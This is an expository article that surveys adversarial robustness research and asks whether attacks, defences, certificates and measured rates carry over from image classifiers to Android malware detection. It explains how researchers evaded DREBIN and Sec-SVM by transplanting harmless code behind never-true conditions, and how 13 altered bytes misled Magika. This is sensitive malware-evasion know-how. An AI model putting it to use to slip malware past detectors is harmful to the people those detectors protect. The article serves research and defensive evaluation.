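# Whether robustness and privacy results carry over between application domains of machine learning

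## What a robustness result says and what carrying it over would mean

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers rely on the same training methods, proofs and measured rates in other application domains, which have different kinds of input and task, such as Android apps, PDF files, speech or text. Researchers and engineers also apply privacy theorems for tables of records to graphs and language. Whether a result still holds in a new domain depends largely on what an attacker can do there.

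A small change to a photograph leaves its content intact, but the size of a change to a program has little to do with whether the program still works. Shifting every pixel of a cat photograph by a barely visible amount still leaves a photograph of a cat. Changing one byte of a Windows program may stop it from loading because, as Suciu, Coull and Johns explain in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), neighbouring bytes depend on one another. Yet appending a megabyte of arbitrary bytes to the file leaves the program working as before, since the new bytes lie outside the program's defined boundaries.

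### What an attacker may do

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, because without one no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

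An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if it fails or wasn't made by altering a clean input. Most experiments use the much narrower norm-bounded attack, in which the attacker may change the numbers fed to the model by at most a fixed distance, usually written ε.

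A picture of three pixels has brightness values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and an altered version has values (0.3, 0.5, 0.7). The changes are 0.1, 0 and −0.2. The l_infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, here 0.2. The l_2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 0.1² + 0² + 0.2², or about 0.22. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 may therefore make this alteration if the budget is measured in l_infinity, but not if it is measured in l_2. Changing more pixels can widen the gap between the two norms. Moving all three pixels by 0.2 leaves the l_infinity distance at 0.2 but raises the l_2 distance to about 0.35.

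Goodfellow gives a practical reason for bounding the attacker this way. Experimenters can't pay people to label every attacked image, but an image close enough to a labelled one presumably shows the same thing, so they can reuse its label. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, whether or not the alteration is visible. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game, useful for basic research, and notes that for malware the relevant alterations would be those that preserve what the code does.

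Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) are harsher in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, noting that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but, for most images, produces a large change in any l_p norm, the family that includes l_2 and l_infinity. They also looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that no human could detect, and found no compelling case. Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded attacker is unrealistic but defend the exercise, arguing that it is precise enough to compute with and that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail harder ones.

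### Training against attacks, and proving that none exist

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs, made afresh as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimization problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the model's adjustable parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of allowed changes δ. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing θ to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

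Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to attack the inner problem. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the input, whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse. PGD moves every number a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step leaves the allowed set, PGD projects the input back to the nearest allowed point. Suppose ε is 0.1 in l_infinity, the step size is 0.05, and the gradient keeps pointing up, down and up for the three-pixel picture. After two steps, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) has become (0.3, 0.4, 1.0). A third step would leave the allowed set, so the projection returns the picture to (0.3, 0.4, 1.0).

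PGD can get stuck at a point that is only locally the worst. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

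They also state that if the worst-case loss is small, no allowed change can fool the network. This guarantee is true by definition, but it covers only changes in S and requires the true maximum loss. PGD gives only the largest loss it found, which may be smaller.

Empirical and certified robustness differ because the value found can fall short of the true maximum. A model is empirically robust if it withstood the attacks that were tried. Such findings have a poor record. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers had shown by 2018 to be weaker than first reported. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe robustness to norm-bounded changes as largely unsolved. Certified robustness requires a certificate, which is a proof that a model's answer on one input cannot change within a stated set of alterations.

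*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of such proofs, describes attacks as giving an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy and certificates as giving a lower bound. If an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 test images and a verifier proves 35 others safe, the model's true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. The remaining 25 images may be vulnerable to a better attack, or the proof method may be too crude to show that they are safe. Exact methods would settle every image, but the problem is NP-complete, and they do not scale to networks of ordinary size. Some methods offer a proof that holds only with high probability, for instance 99.9%.

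Researchers disagree about how much a user can trust a certificate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) treats a certificate with a large enough radius as a signal that the prediction is trustworthy under the stated threat model, even if an attacker has already altered the input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position* (not the paper by Rando and colleagues with the same short title), argue that adversarial examples can also receive certificates. They add that a model that gives every input the same answer would be certifiable everywhere but mostly wrong.

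An assumption about how far the attacker moved the input reconciles the two views. If the attacker moved it by less than the certified radius, the original input lies inside the certified region and gets the same answer, so the attack had no effect, though the answer may have been wrong from the start. If the attacker moved it further, the certificate may apply to a wrong answer that the attack caused.

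### Objects and the numbers computed from them

So far the attacker has edited the list of numbers that a model receives, but real attackers edit objects such as apps, files and recordings. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space and the set of lists the feature space. A feature mapping φ maps each object z to its list x = φ(z).

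Turning a list of feature values back into an object is easy for a digital image, whose features are its pixels, but usually not for software. Suppose the features are the shares of each byte value in a file. Two files with the same bytes in a different order produce the same list, and a list whose shares add up to more than one belongs to no file. An attacker may therefore compute the ideal list and have no program that matches it. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on malware detectors, still names this inverse mapping problem as the reason pixel-style attacks do not apply directly to programs. Even when a matching edit exists, it tends to require others. Adding a call to a system function, for example, also means adding valid parameters and imports, which change other features in ways the attacker did not choose.

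A realizable attack produces a working object, such as malware that still runs. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that such an attack can exist only if there is also an attack on the feature list, within limits loose enough to allow any feature list a real object could have. However, a successful attack on the feature list need not correspond to any real object.

This runs in the opposite direction from Carlini and colleagues' defence of norm bounds, and much of the later evidence depends on the difference. With images, the changes inside a small norm ball are only some of those a real attacker can make. A model's failure against them is therefore evidence that it is vulnerable in the real setting, but success proves little. Pierazzi and colleagues' loose limits on feature lists allow all the changes a real attacker can make, along with many that are impossible. Success against this larger set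 is evidence of robustness in the real setting, while failure proves little because it may depend on an impossible change.

A norm ball around a program's bytes includes one-byte edits that break the program and excludes harmless changes such as appending a megabyte of data. Success or failure inside the ball therefore settles nothing about real attackers, though either may turn out to be informative in practice.

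### An attack, a defence, a theorem, a number

People who say that a result "generalizes" from images to malware may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

An attack carries over if the method still produces errors on the new kind of object. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, took a search method designed to find text that misleads language models and applied it to Magika, the model that Gmail used to decide which specialised scanner should examine an attachment. The main change they had to make was to let the search replace bytes inside the file instead of adding text at the end. Altering 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. Carrying a method over to a new domain in this way is different from attack transferability, where an input made to fool one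 model tends to fool another as well.

Defences have a more mixed history. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tests whether training models on altered inputs that need not be realistic protects them from realistic attacks in three domains. The training did nothing for malware detection, gave partial protection for text, and brought a detector of botnet traffic (the communications of hijacked computers) to 99.70% accuracy under attack. In the botnet case, the realistic and unrealistic attacks tended to change the same features, which probably explains the success. As *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) argues, robustness depends on both the model and the threat, so even within malware detection, training against one family of changes may not help against another.

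Theorems pose a different difficulty, because a theorem cannot stop being true. Sometimes its guarantee can be converted to cover a different kind of attack. Cullen and colleagues work out what a certificate in one norm implies about an attacker who uses another. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values, an l_2 certificate of radius 0.5 also gives a much smaller guarantee in l_infinity. It rules out every l_infinity change up to 0.5 divided by the square root of 3,072, which is about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

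The same kind of certificate may be valid for a malware detector, guaranteeing that no change within distance ε alters the verdict, but a malware author can leave the certified region by appending a megabyte to the file. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, conclude that guarantees for small changes are not applicable here, and start instead from the program edits available to an attacker. They call a detector robust if no sequence of these edits, however long, can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. They then prove that this holds whenever the edits can only raise the feature values and higher values can only raise the detector's maliciousness score. The proof assumes a list of available edits rather than a limit on the size of the change, so the guarantee may fail if an attacker can make an edit that is not on the list.

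The same thing can happen with proofs that don't involve distance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which a company gives an auditor a cryptographic proof that its model is accurate on a set of audit data, without revealing the model. A company that knew the audit data beforehand could prepare its training data so that the model passed with over 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same source. The cryptography was sound, but inferring later performance from the audit required audit data independent of the model, and the proof did not enforce that.

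Differential privacy bounds how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output. A similar gap can arise here because the guarantee depends on what counts as one record.

Measured numbers carry over least easily. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs that an attack turns into errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that control machines, warns that such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. They may not be comparable even when the domain, network design and attacker's budget are the same. Suciu and colleagues ran one attack, with 10,000 appended bytes, against a single network design trained on three collections of Windows programs. The attack succeeded 1% of the time against the version trained on about 8,600 programs, 33% against the one trained on a public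 collection of 900,000, and 71% against the one trained on 12.5 million.

### What to ask of each domain

To judge whether any of these results carries over to another domain, one has to know which changes an attacker there can make, what those changes must preserve, who or what checks that they preserve it, and what resources they require.

Gilmer and colleagues' example of a pirated boxing match shows that, even with images, an attacker's changes can go far outside the norm ball. The pirate wants to get a video stream past an automatic copyright filter. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on his side and will tolerate a lot as long as the match remains watchable. A malware author can make different kinds of changes, and Pierazzi and colleagues group the limits on them under four headings: the edits available, the behaviour to preserve, plausibility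 to a human inspector, and survival of routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code.

A person can check an altered image at a glance, so this step is easy to overlook. Nasr and colleagues point out that whether a file is malicious depends on whether it does damage, not on human judgment. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues run a set of tests instead. A claim that altered malware "still works" therefore means that it passed the tests that were run.

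Counting changes still has some value as a measure of how difficult an attack is. Nasr and colleagues concede that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is no more conspicuous than one with ten, but they keep the count as a rough gauge of difficulty. After they strengthened Magika, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Edits of equal size can still differ greatly in difficulty. Off-the-shelf tools can automatically add a section to a Windows program, as Gimenez and colleagues note, but removing one of its built-in references to system functions requires the source code, which a criminal who rents the malware may not have. The easiest attack may not involve machine learning at all. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could design subtle stickers for the sign or knock it over.

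## Image classifiers: other norms and physical objects

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack, separately for each dataset and attack budget. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in l_infinity, so the attacker can change every brightness value by up to eight steps on a 0 to 255 scale. In a second CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker can change the image by an l_2 distance of up to 0.5. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the l_infinity budget is 4/255.

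The scores come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Generalist++* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, lists them as two types of APGD, plus FAB and Square. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so an experimenter can't weaken it by choosing bad settings. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Square tries random square-shaped changes, without using gradients, and keeps the ones that make the model do worse. An image counts towards the score only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

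AutoAttack includes Square partly to detect gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without removing nearby adversarial examples. PGD then fails and the model looks robust, although an attack that doesn't use the gradient can still fool it. Even with Square, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as any attack does.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The best CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under l_infinity attack, and the best in the l_2 ranking reaches 87.28%. The ImageNet record is 62.12%. All three records use MeanSparse, a technique that suppresses small variations in the internal features of a model that has already had adversarial training. The records date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. Mądry and colleagues reported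 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, before AutoAttack existed.

Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. The record holders correctly classify 93.6% of unaltered images in CIFAR-10 and 78.8% in ImageNet, while the best ordinary models reach 99.5% and 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap on ImageNet fell from 17.9 to 8.5 percentage points.

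Goodfellow proposes choosing between such models according to how often one expects an attack. Suppose the best ordinary ImageNet model misclassifies every attacked image. The most robust model would then make fewer mistakes overall only if attacks made up more than about 16% of inputs. On CIFAR-10 the threshold would be about 7%. Both figures assume that attackers stay within the benchmark's limit on how much they can change an image.

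### From one norm to another

The l_1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. For the three-pixel picture with changes of 0.1, 0 and −0.2, it is 0.3. An attacker limited by the l_1 norm can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels and turn them from black to white, whereas one limited by the l_infinity norm can change every pixel, but only slightly.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 models against l_infinity attacks, l_1 attacks, or both. The l_infinity budget was 4/255, half the RobustBench figure. The l_1 budget was about 7.8, enough to change seven of an image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1. The model trained on l_infinity attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them but only 16.4% against l_1 attacks. Robustness carried over better for the model trained on l_1 attacks, which kept 66.2% accuracy against them and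 53.4% against l_infinity attacks.

The obvious remedy is to train on both attacks. In the "max" version, the trainer runs both attacks on each training image and keeps whichever gives the higher loss. In the "avg" version, the model trains on both altered images. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly whichever attack is used. "Max" training reached 61.1% and "avg" training 59.4%. If the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict, a single model could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the scores that the two models trained on a single attack achieved against that attack. Robustness to both is therefore possible in this case, but "max" training fell about five points short of that figure, and training time grows with each attack added.

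Tramèr and Boneh trace the conflict to the features a model relies on, using an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak ones, which are mostly noise but slightly correlated with the class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 for class +1 and −200 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

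An l_infinity attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 can make the weak features of class +1 look exactly like those of class −1, but barely moves the strong feature. An l_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2. A model that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the l_infinity attacker, while a model that relies on the sum of the weak features resists only the l_1 attacker.

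Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. After the l_infinity attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that still points to +1 and weak features that now point to −1. An input of class −1 has the same statistics after the l_1 attack, because the attacker has flipped its strong feature and left the weak ones alone. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier's error is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that photographs are far more complicated than these inputs, and the five-point loss on CIFAR-10 is much milder than the total conflict in the theorem.

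Results were worse on MNIST, the easier dataset, partly because of gradient masking. Separate models reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against l_infinity, l_1 and l_2 attacks, but the best model trained on all three had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and the model learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold that the l_infinity attacker couldn't reach. The l_1 and l_2 attackers could push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient was zero below it, so the gradient-based attacks used in training had no gradient to follow. The model appeared to be learning to resist l_1 and l_2 attacks until the experimenters tried attacks that need no gradient.

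Robustness carried over even less between l_infinity attacks and small rotations and shifts of the picture. The CIFAR-10 model trained on l_infinity attacks had 8.9% accuracy against rotations and shifts. A model trained on rotations and shifts had 82.5% accuracy against those and 0.0% against l_infinity attacks. "Max" training on both brought union accuracy to 65.7%, but an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with less noise, a mixture the training had not covered, cut this to 56.0%.

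Later methods have improved on this only gradually. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each input to specialised sub-networks and reports a union accuracy over l_1, l_2 and l_infinity of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reaches 39.65%, up from 37.52%. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. One set allows four times as much l_infinity change as the other, so a union accuracy is hard to interpret without its budgets.

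Papers also differ in what they mean by "union" accuracy. *Generalist++* uses the term for the average of a model's accuracies under l_infinity and l_2 attacks, which can never be lower than the true union accuracy and is usually higher. For Tramèr and Boneh's "max" model on CIFAR-10, the average over its two norms was 64.1% and the union accuracy was 61.1%.

### Stickers and eyeglass frames

A sticker covers a small part of a picture but can change that part as much as the attacker likes. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether two defences built for norm-bounded attacks also stop this kind of attack. The defences were adversarial training with PGD and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer.

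The experimenters simulated three attacks by altering digital images, without printing anything, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the models. The first attack coloured in a pair of eyeglass frames, covering 6.5% of the image, to stop a classifier from recognising ten people. The second added stickers to images of 40 stop signs, and the third placed a square patch on the image. Working digitally makes the simulated attacker somewhat stronger than a real one, whose sticker has to survive printing and work from several angles.

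Neither defence did well against the glasses. The best adversarially trained models were less than 70% accurate even with no attack, and less than 40% accurate under strong attacks. The accuracy of smoothed models fell below 20% under fairly weak attacks and was often close to zero under strong ones. The table gives accuracy under the other two attacks, with the patch applied to faces at four sizes.

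| Defence | Stop-sign stickers | Patch over 5% of face image | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training, l_infinity | 42.5% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 62.5% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Training on rectangles | 90.5% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

Against the smaller patches, both norm-based defences did worse than no defence. Failed training does not explain this, because the adversarially trained face model in the table kept 73.6% accuracy when PGD could change every pixel by up to eight brightness steps, an attack that reduced the undefended model to 0%. The defence lost most of its benefit when the attack was not the one it was built for.

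The last row shows the alternative that Wu and colleagues proposed, which is adversarial training with a different set of allowed changes. The trainer slides a grey rectangle across the image to find where it raises the loss most, runs PGD inside the rectangle with a very loose limit on the pixel values, and trains the model on the result. Although glasses aren't rectangular, this training also protected against the frames much better than either norm-based defence, probably because the rectangle and the frames both cover a limited area with content the attacker chooses.

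The training rectangles behind this protection covered about 10% of each face image, and accuracy collapsed once the patch reached 25%. The defended traffic-sign model in the table also classified fewer unaltered signs correctly, 92.5% against 98.7% for the undefended one. With only 40 stop signs, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the gap between 42.5% and 90.5% is convincing but small differences in that column would not be.

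### Retraining on other images

Engineers often take a network trained on a large, general set of images and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own. Whether robustness carries over between image tasks depends on whether they reuse the training method or the trained model.

PGD training carries over fairly well as a method. Wu and colleagues applied it afresh to traffic signs, and their best model kept 86.8% accuracy against l_infinity changes of eight steps, compared with 24.7% for the undefended model. The resulting accuracies carry over less well. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have images of the same size, and RobustBench uses the same l_infinity budget for both, but the record robust accuracy is 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 75.28% on CIFAR-10.

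A trained model's weaknesses tend to persist if most of the network stays fixed. In linear probing, the engineer freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared networks trained on ImageNet with and without labels, and found that their vulnerability on ImageNet correlated strongly with their vulnerability on other datasets after linear probing. This makes sense because the frozen layers compute the same features as before, so an alteration that badly distorted those features will still distort them. The correlation is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen one is robust, because all of the models may do badly even if their ranking stays the same.

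Full fine-tuning changes every layer, so there is much less reason to expect robustness to survive it. Even a little further training on the same dataset can weaken it. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from a CIFAR-10 model robust to l_infinity attacks and fine-tuned it for three passes through the data on each of 21 attack types in turn. Training on pixel attacks left the model less robust to them than before.

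The images used for fine-tuning may also affect robustness, so *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes both bird species and dog breeds, which also appear in the original training collection, and DomainNet, where the kind of image changes much more. A robustness score measured before fine-tuning is at best a reason to pick one starting model over another, and the fine-tuned classifier needs its own test.

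### What the norm-bounded test is good for

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit. The most restricted must make changes that no observer could detect. Others need only preserve the content, avoid looking suspicious, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement, and the least restricted can submit anything. The norm-bounded attacker is closest to the most restricted group, for which they found no compelling real example.

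In norm-bounded tests, the attacker also starts from a random image, while many real attackers choose their own. The most robust ImageNet model misclassifies about 21% of unaltered test images, so an attacker who can choose any image may not need to alter it. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who finds one misclassified image can send it repeatedly.

The physical attacks are open to the same criticism. Gilmer and colleagues argue that someone trying to get past a face-recognition checkpoint with a human guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the machine, than with odd glasses that fool only the machine. They also note that a self-driving car has to handle stop signs that have blown over or were never put up. A sign classifier that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs is not obviously an improvement.

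One reply is that the norm ball is a toy problem but a good one for research, because its rules are clear and defenders find it very hard to win. Goodfellow, who makes this argument, had hoped that a simple idea would solve the toy problem and also work on inputs that are harder to score. By 2018 he was disappointed, because the best defences came from training directly on the benchmark's measure and did not generalise outside the norm ball. The sticker results a year later were consistent with this.

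The other reply is Carlini and colleagues' argument that norm robustness is a minimum requirement. This is persuasive when the attacker controls the image file, for example when uploading a picture to a content filter, because the attacker can then adjust every pixel. It is weaker when the attacker can only place a sticker on an object. Tramèr and Boneh's model trained on rotations and shifts failed the l_infinity test completely but still classified 82.5% of images correctly under the attack it was trained for. If attackers could only rotate and shift images, failing the l_infinity test would have been a poor reason to reject the model.

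## Android apps: hardening a feature vector against changes to real programs

DREBIN detects malicious Android apps without running them. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Drebin* for use on the phone itself, which has too little computing power to monitor apps as they run. DREBIN collects information about what an app declares and contains, such as the permissions it requests, the web addresses in its code, the system functions it calls and the names of its screens. It records these as a long list of ones and zeros, where each position stands for one possible item and is 1 if the app has it.

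A linear classifier then scores the list. Each position has a weight, positive for items typical of malware and negative for items typical of harmless apps. The score is the sum of the weights of the items present, plus a constant, and the classifier labels an app as malware if its score is above zero. Arp and colleagues report that DREBIN detected 94% of the malware in a collection of apps. According to Security Affairs' *DREBIN Android app detects 94 percent of mobile malware*, the collection held 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, and DREBIN wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless apps.

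### Capping the weights

A few features can have much of the total weight in such a classifier, so an attacker may need to change only those. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), DREBIN's detection rate fell to 60% when an attacker who knew the model changed two features. The paper proposes Sec-SVM, a version of the classifier that limits the size of every weight during training to spread the evidence over more features. Sec-SVM's detection rate fell to 60% only after 15 changes.

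Suppose an app has a malware score of 3 and the attacker adds features typical of harmless apps, each with a weight of −0.5. Six of them bring the score to zero, and a seventh takes it below. If the cap limits weights to 0.25 in either direction, the attacker needs 13 such features. The cap also provides a small certificate that no combination of 12 changes to the list can take the score below zero, because no single change can move it by more than 0.25.

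Changing the six extra features may take a malware author very little work, because one piece of added code can bring in many features. Suppose a screen copied from a harmless app adds six harmless features and two suspicious ones, all with capped weights and all new to the malware. Each such screen lowers the score by 1, so four are enough to evade the capped detector, even though they change 32 features. If the app never runs the added code, its user notices nothing. The certificate is still correct, but the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

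### From the ideal list to a working app

Pierazzi and colleagues tested this by building the altered apps. They faced the inverse mapping problem described earlier because DREBIN's feature mapping is neither invertible nor differentiable. The entries in its feature vectors are all yes or no, so there is no gradient for predicting how a small edit to the code would change them.

Pierazzi and colleagues write the result of a real edit as

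φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

Here z is the original app, T(z) the edited app and x the original feature list. δ* is the change the attacker would ideally make to the list, and η is the side-effect features, which change only because the edited app has to work and look genuine. The paper compares these side effects to the projection step in PGD. An attacker can calculate the nearest allowed point for a picture, but generally can't work out an app's side effects exactly in advance, and they may raise or lower the score. Some harmless features came with so much suspicious code that adding them would have made the app look more malicious.

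They also prove that this difficulty disappears if the attacker knows edits that can set any feature to any allowed value without changing the others. Every successful attack on the feature vector then has a matching real attack. This condition roughly holds for editing the pixels of a digital image, but not for editing an app.

Any real attack also has to satisfy the four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues set out. They criticise earlier attacks on Android detectors for neglecting some of these constraints. One attack only added lines to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. A defender could remove many of these lines by looking for permissions that the code never uses, so routine clean-up would defeat the attack. Another attack moved code around inside the malware but failed to preserve its behaviour, breaking most of the apps it altered.

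Pierazzi and colleagues limit the available transformations in their own attack to adding code from real harmless apps, so the malicious code stays as it was. To preserve semantics, they put the added code behind a condition that is never true. The condition is hard for an automatic analyser to resolve, so clean-up tools don't recognise the code as unused. The altered apps are plausible mainly because the added code is genuine, but the attack also limits new permissions. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, but they describe this as only a basic check because it couldn't explore everything an app does.

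### What the 100% leaves out

The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. Every altered app that the tool managed to produce evaded its target, whether DREBIN or Sec-SVM. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. The attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade plain DREBIN, but the resulting apps were similar on measures such as size. Most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps.

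The 100% figure excludes apps on which the code-editing tool crashed. When the attack stopped once the score fell below zero, the tool worked for 89.5% of apps against DREBIN and 80.4% against Sec-SVM. When the attack aimed for a score typical of harmless apps, these figures fell to 85% and 73.3%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker could presumably fix. Still, failures were more common against Sec-SVM, probably because the tool had to move more code, so the cap did make the attack somewhat harder.

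Sec-SVM also detected less malware than DREBIN before any attack. It detected 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 69%, while DREBIN detected 5,330, or 90%. If attackers use the original app whenever the modified one crashes, about 90.6% of malware gets past DREBIN under attack and about 86.5% gets past Sec-SVM. The cap therefore reduced the share of malware getting through by about four percentage points under attack, but raised it by about 20 points when nobody attacked. A different score threshold might improve this trade-off. Pierazzi and colleagues also attribute part of Sec-SVM's weaker performance to minor problems in training their version.

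Pierazzi and colleagues divided the apps into training and test sets at random rather than by date. A detector in use has to judge apps newer than those it learned from, and it tends to do worse as malware changes. A random split removes this problem, so 90% is probably too high an estimate of DREBIN's detection rate in use. The random split also makes evasion harder, because the detector is most confident on apps that resemble its training data. They chose this harder test because, with a split by date, they couldn't have told whether an app evaded detection because of their changes or because malware had changed since the training data was collected.

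### Training on attacked apps

Adversarial training is the other obvious way to harden a detector, and the recipe from image classification seems easy to apply to a binary feature vector. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues examined when it works for Android malware in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, revised November 2025). Their framework, Rubik, varies the data, the feature representation, the type of classifier and the training settings. The settings include how many features an attack may change, what share of the training malware is attacked, and whether the attacked examples must correspond to working apps. They trained more than 1,000 models over more than six months. Trying every combination would have required 26,880 models.

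They compared two feature representations. DREBIN's was cut from about 1.5 million features to the 10,000 most distinctive, nearly all of which are zero for any one app. RAMDA is denser, with only 379 features. They trained a deep neural network, a linear classifier like DREBIN's and a shallow decision tree on each representation.

Two of the training attacks, PGD and JSMA, edit only the feature list, and the result needn't correspond to any real app. Both use gradients, but JSMA tends to produce examples that fool the model less decisively. The other two attacks, the code-transplant attack of Pierazzi and colleagues and EvadeDroid, are realizable. EvadeDroid is a black-box attack that uses only the detector's verdicts. The table shows the robust accuracy that Bostani and colleagues attribute to the training, for the neural network on one collection of about 150,000 apps.

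| Attack used in training | DREBIN features, tested on transplants | DREBIN features, tested on EvadeDroid | RAMDA features, tested on transplants | RAMDA features, tested on EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants (realizable) | 63.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| EvadeDroid (realizable) | 0.0% | 17.7% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| JSMA (list only) | 59.3% | 48.4% | 47.8% | 61.0% |
| PGD (list only) | 32.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% | 57.6% |

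The attacks could change up to 50 DREBIN features or 90 RAMDA features, except in the EvadeDroid row, where the limits were 80 and 50. JSMA and PGD gave similar results at those limits.

With DREBIN features, training on realizable examples protected the network only against the attack used in training, and training on EvadeDroid examples did not work very well even against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA examples, which may describe impossible apps, gave much broader protection. With RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid examples worked best against both attacks. Whether realistic training examples help therefore depends partly on the feature representation.

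Bostani and colleagues attribute these differences to whether the training examples and the attack alter the same features. EvadeDroid's examples on RAMDA often altered features that the transplant attack would later use, so the network learned not to rely on them. The botnet case involved the same kind of overlap. A short feature list makes overlap more likely because the attacks have fewer features to choose from.

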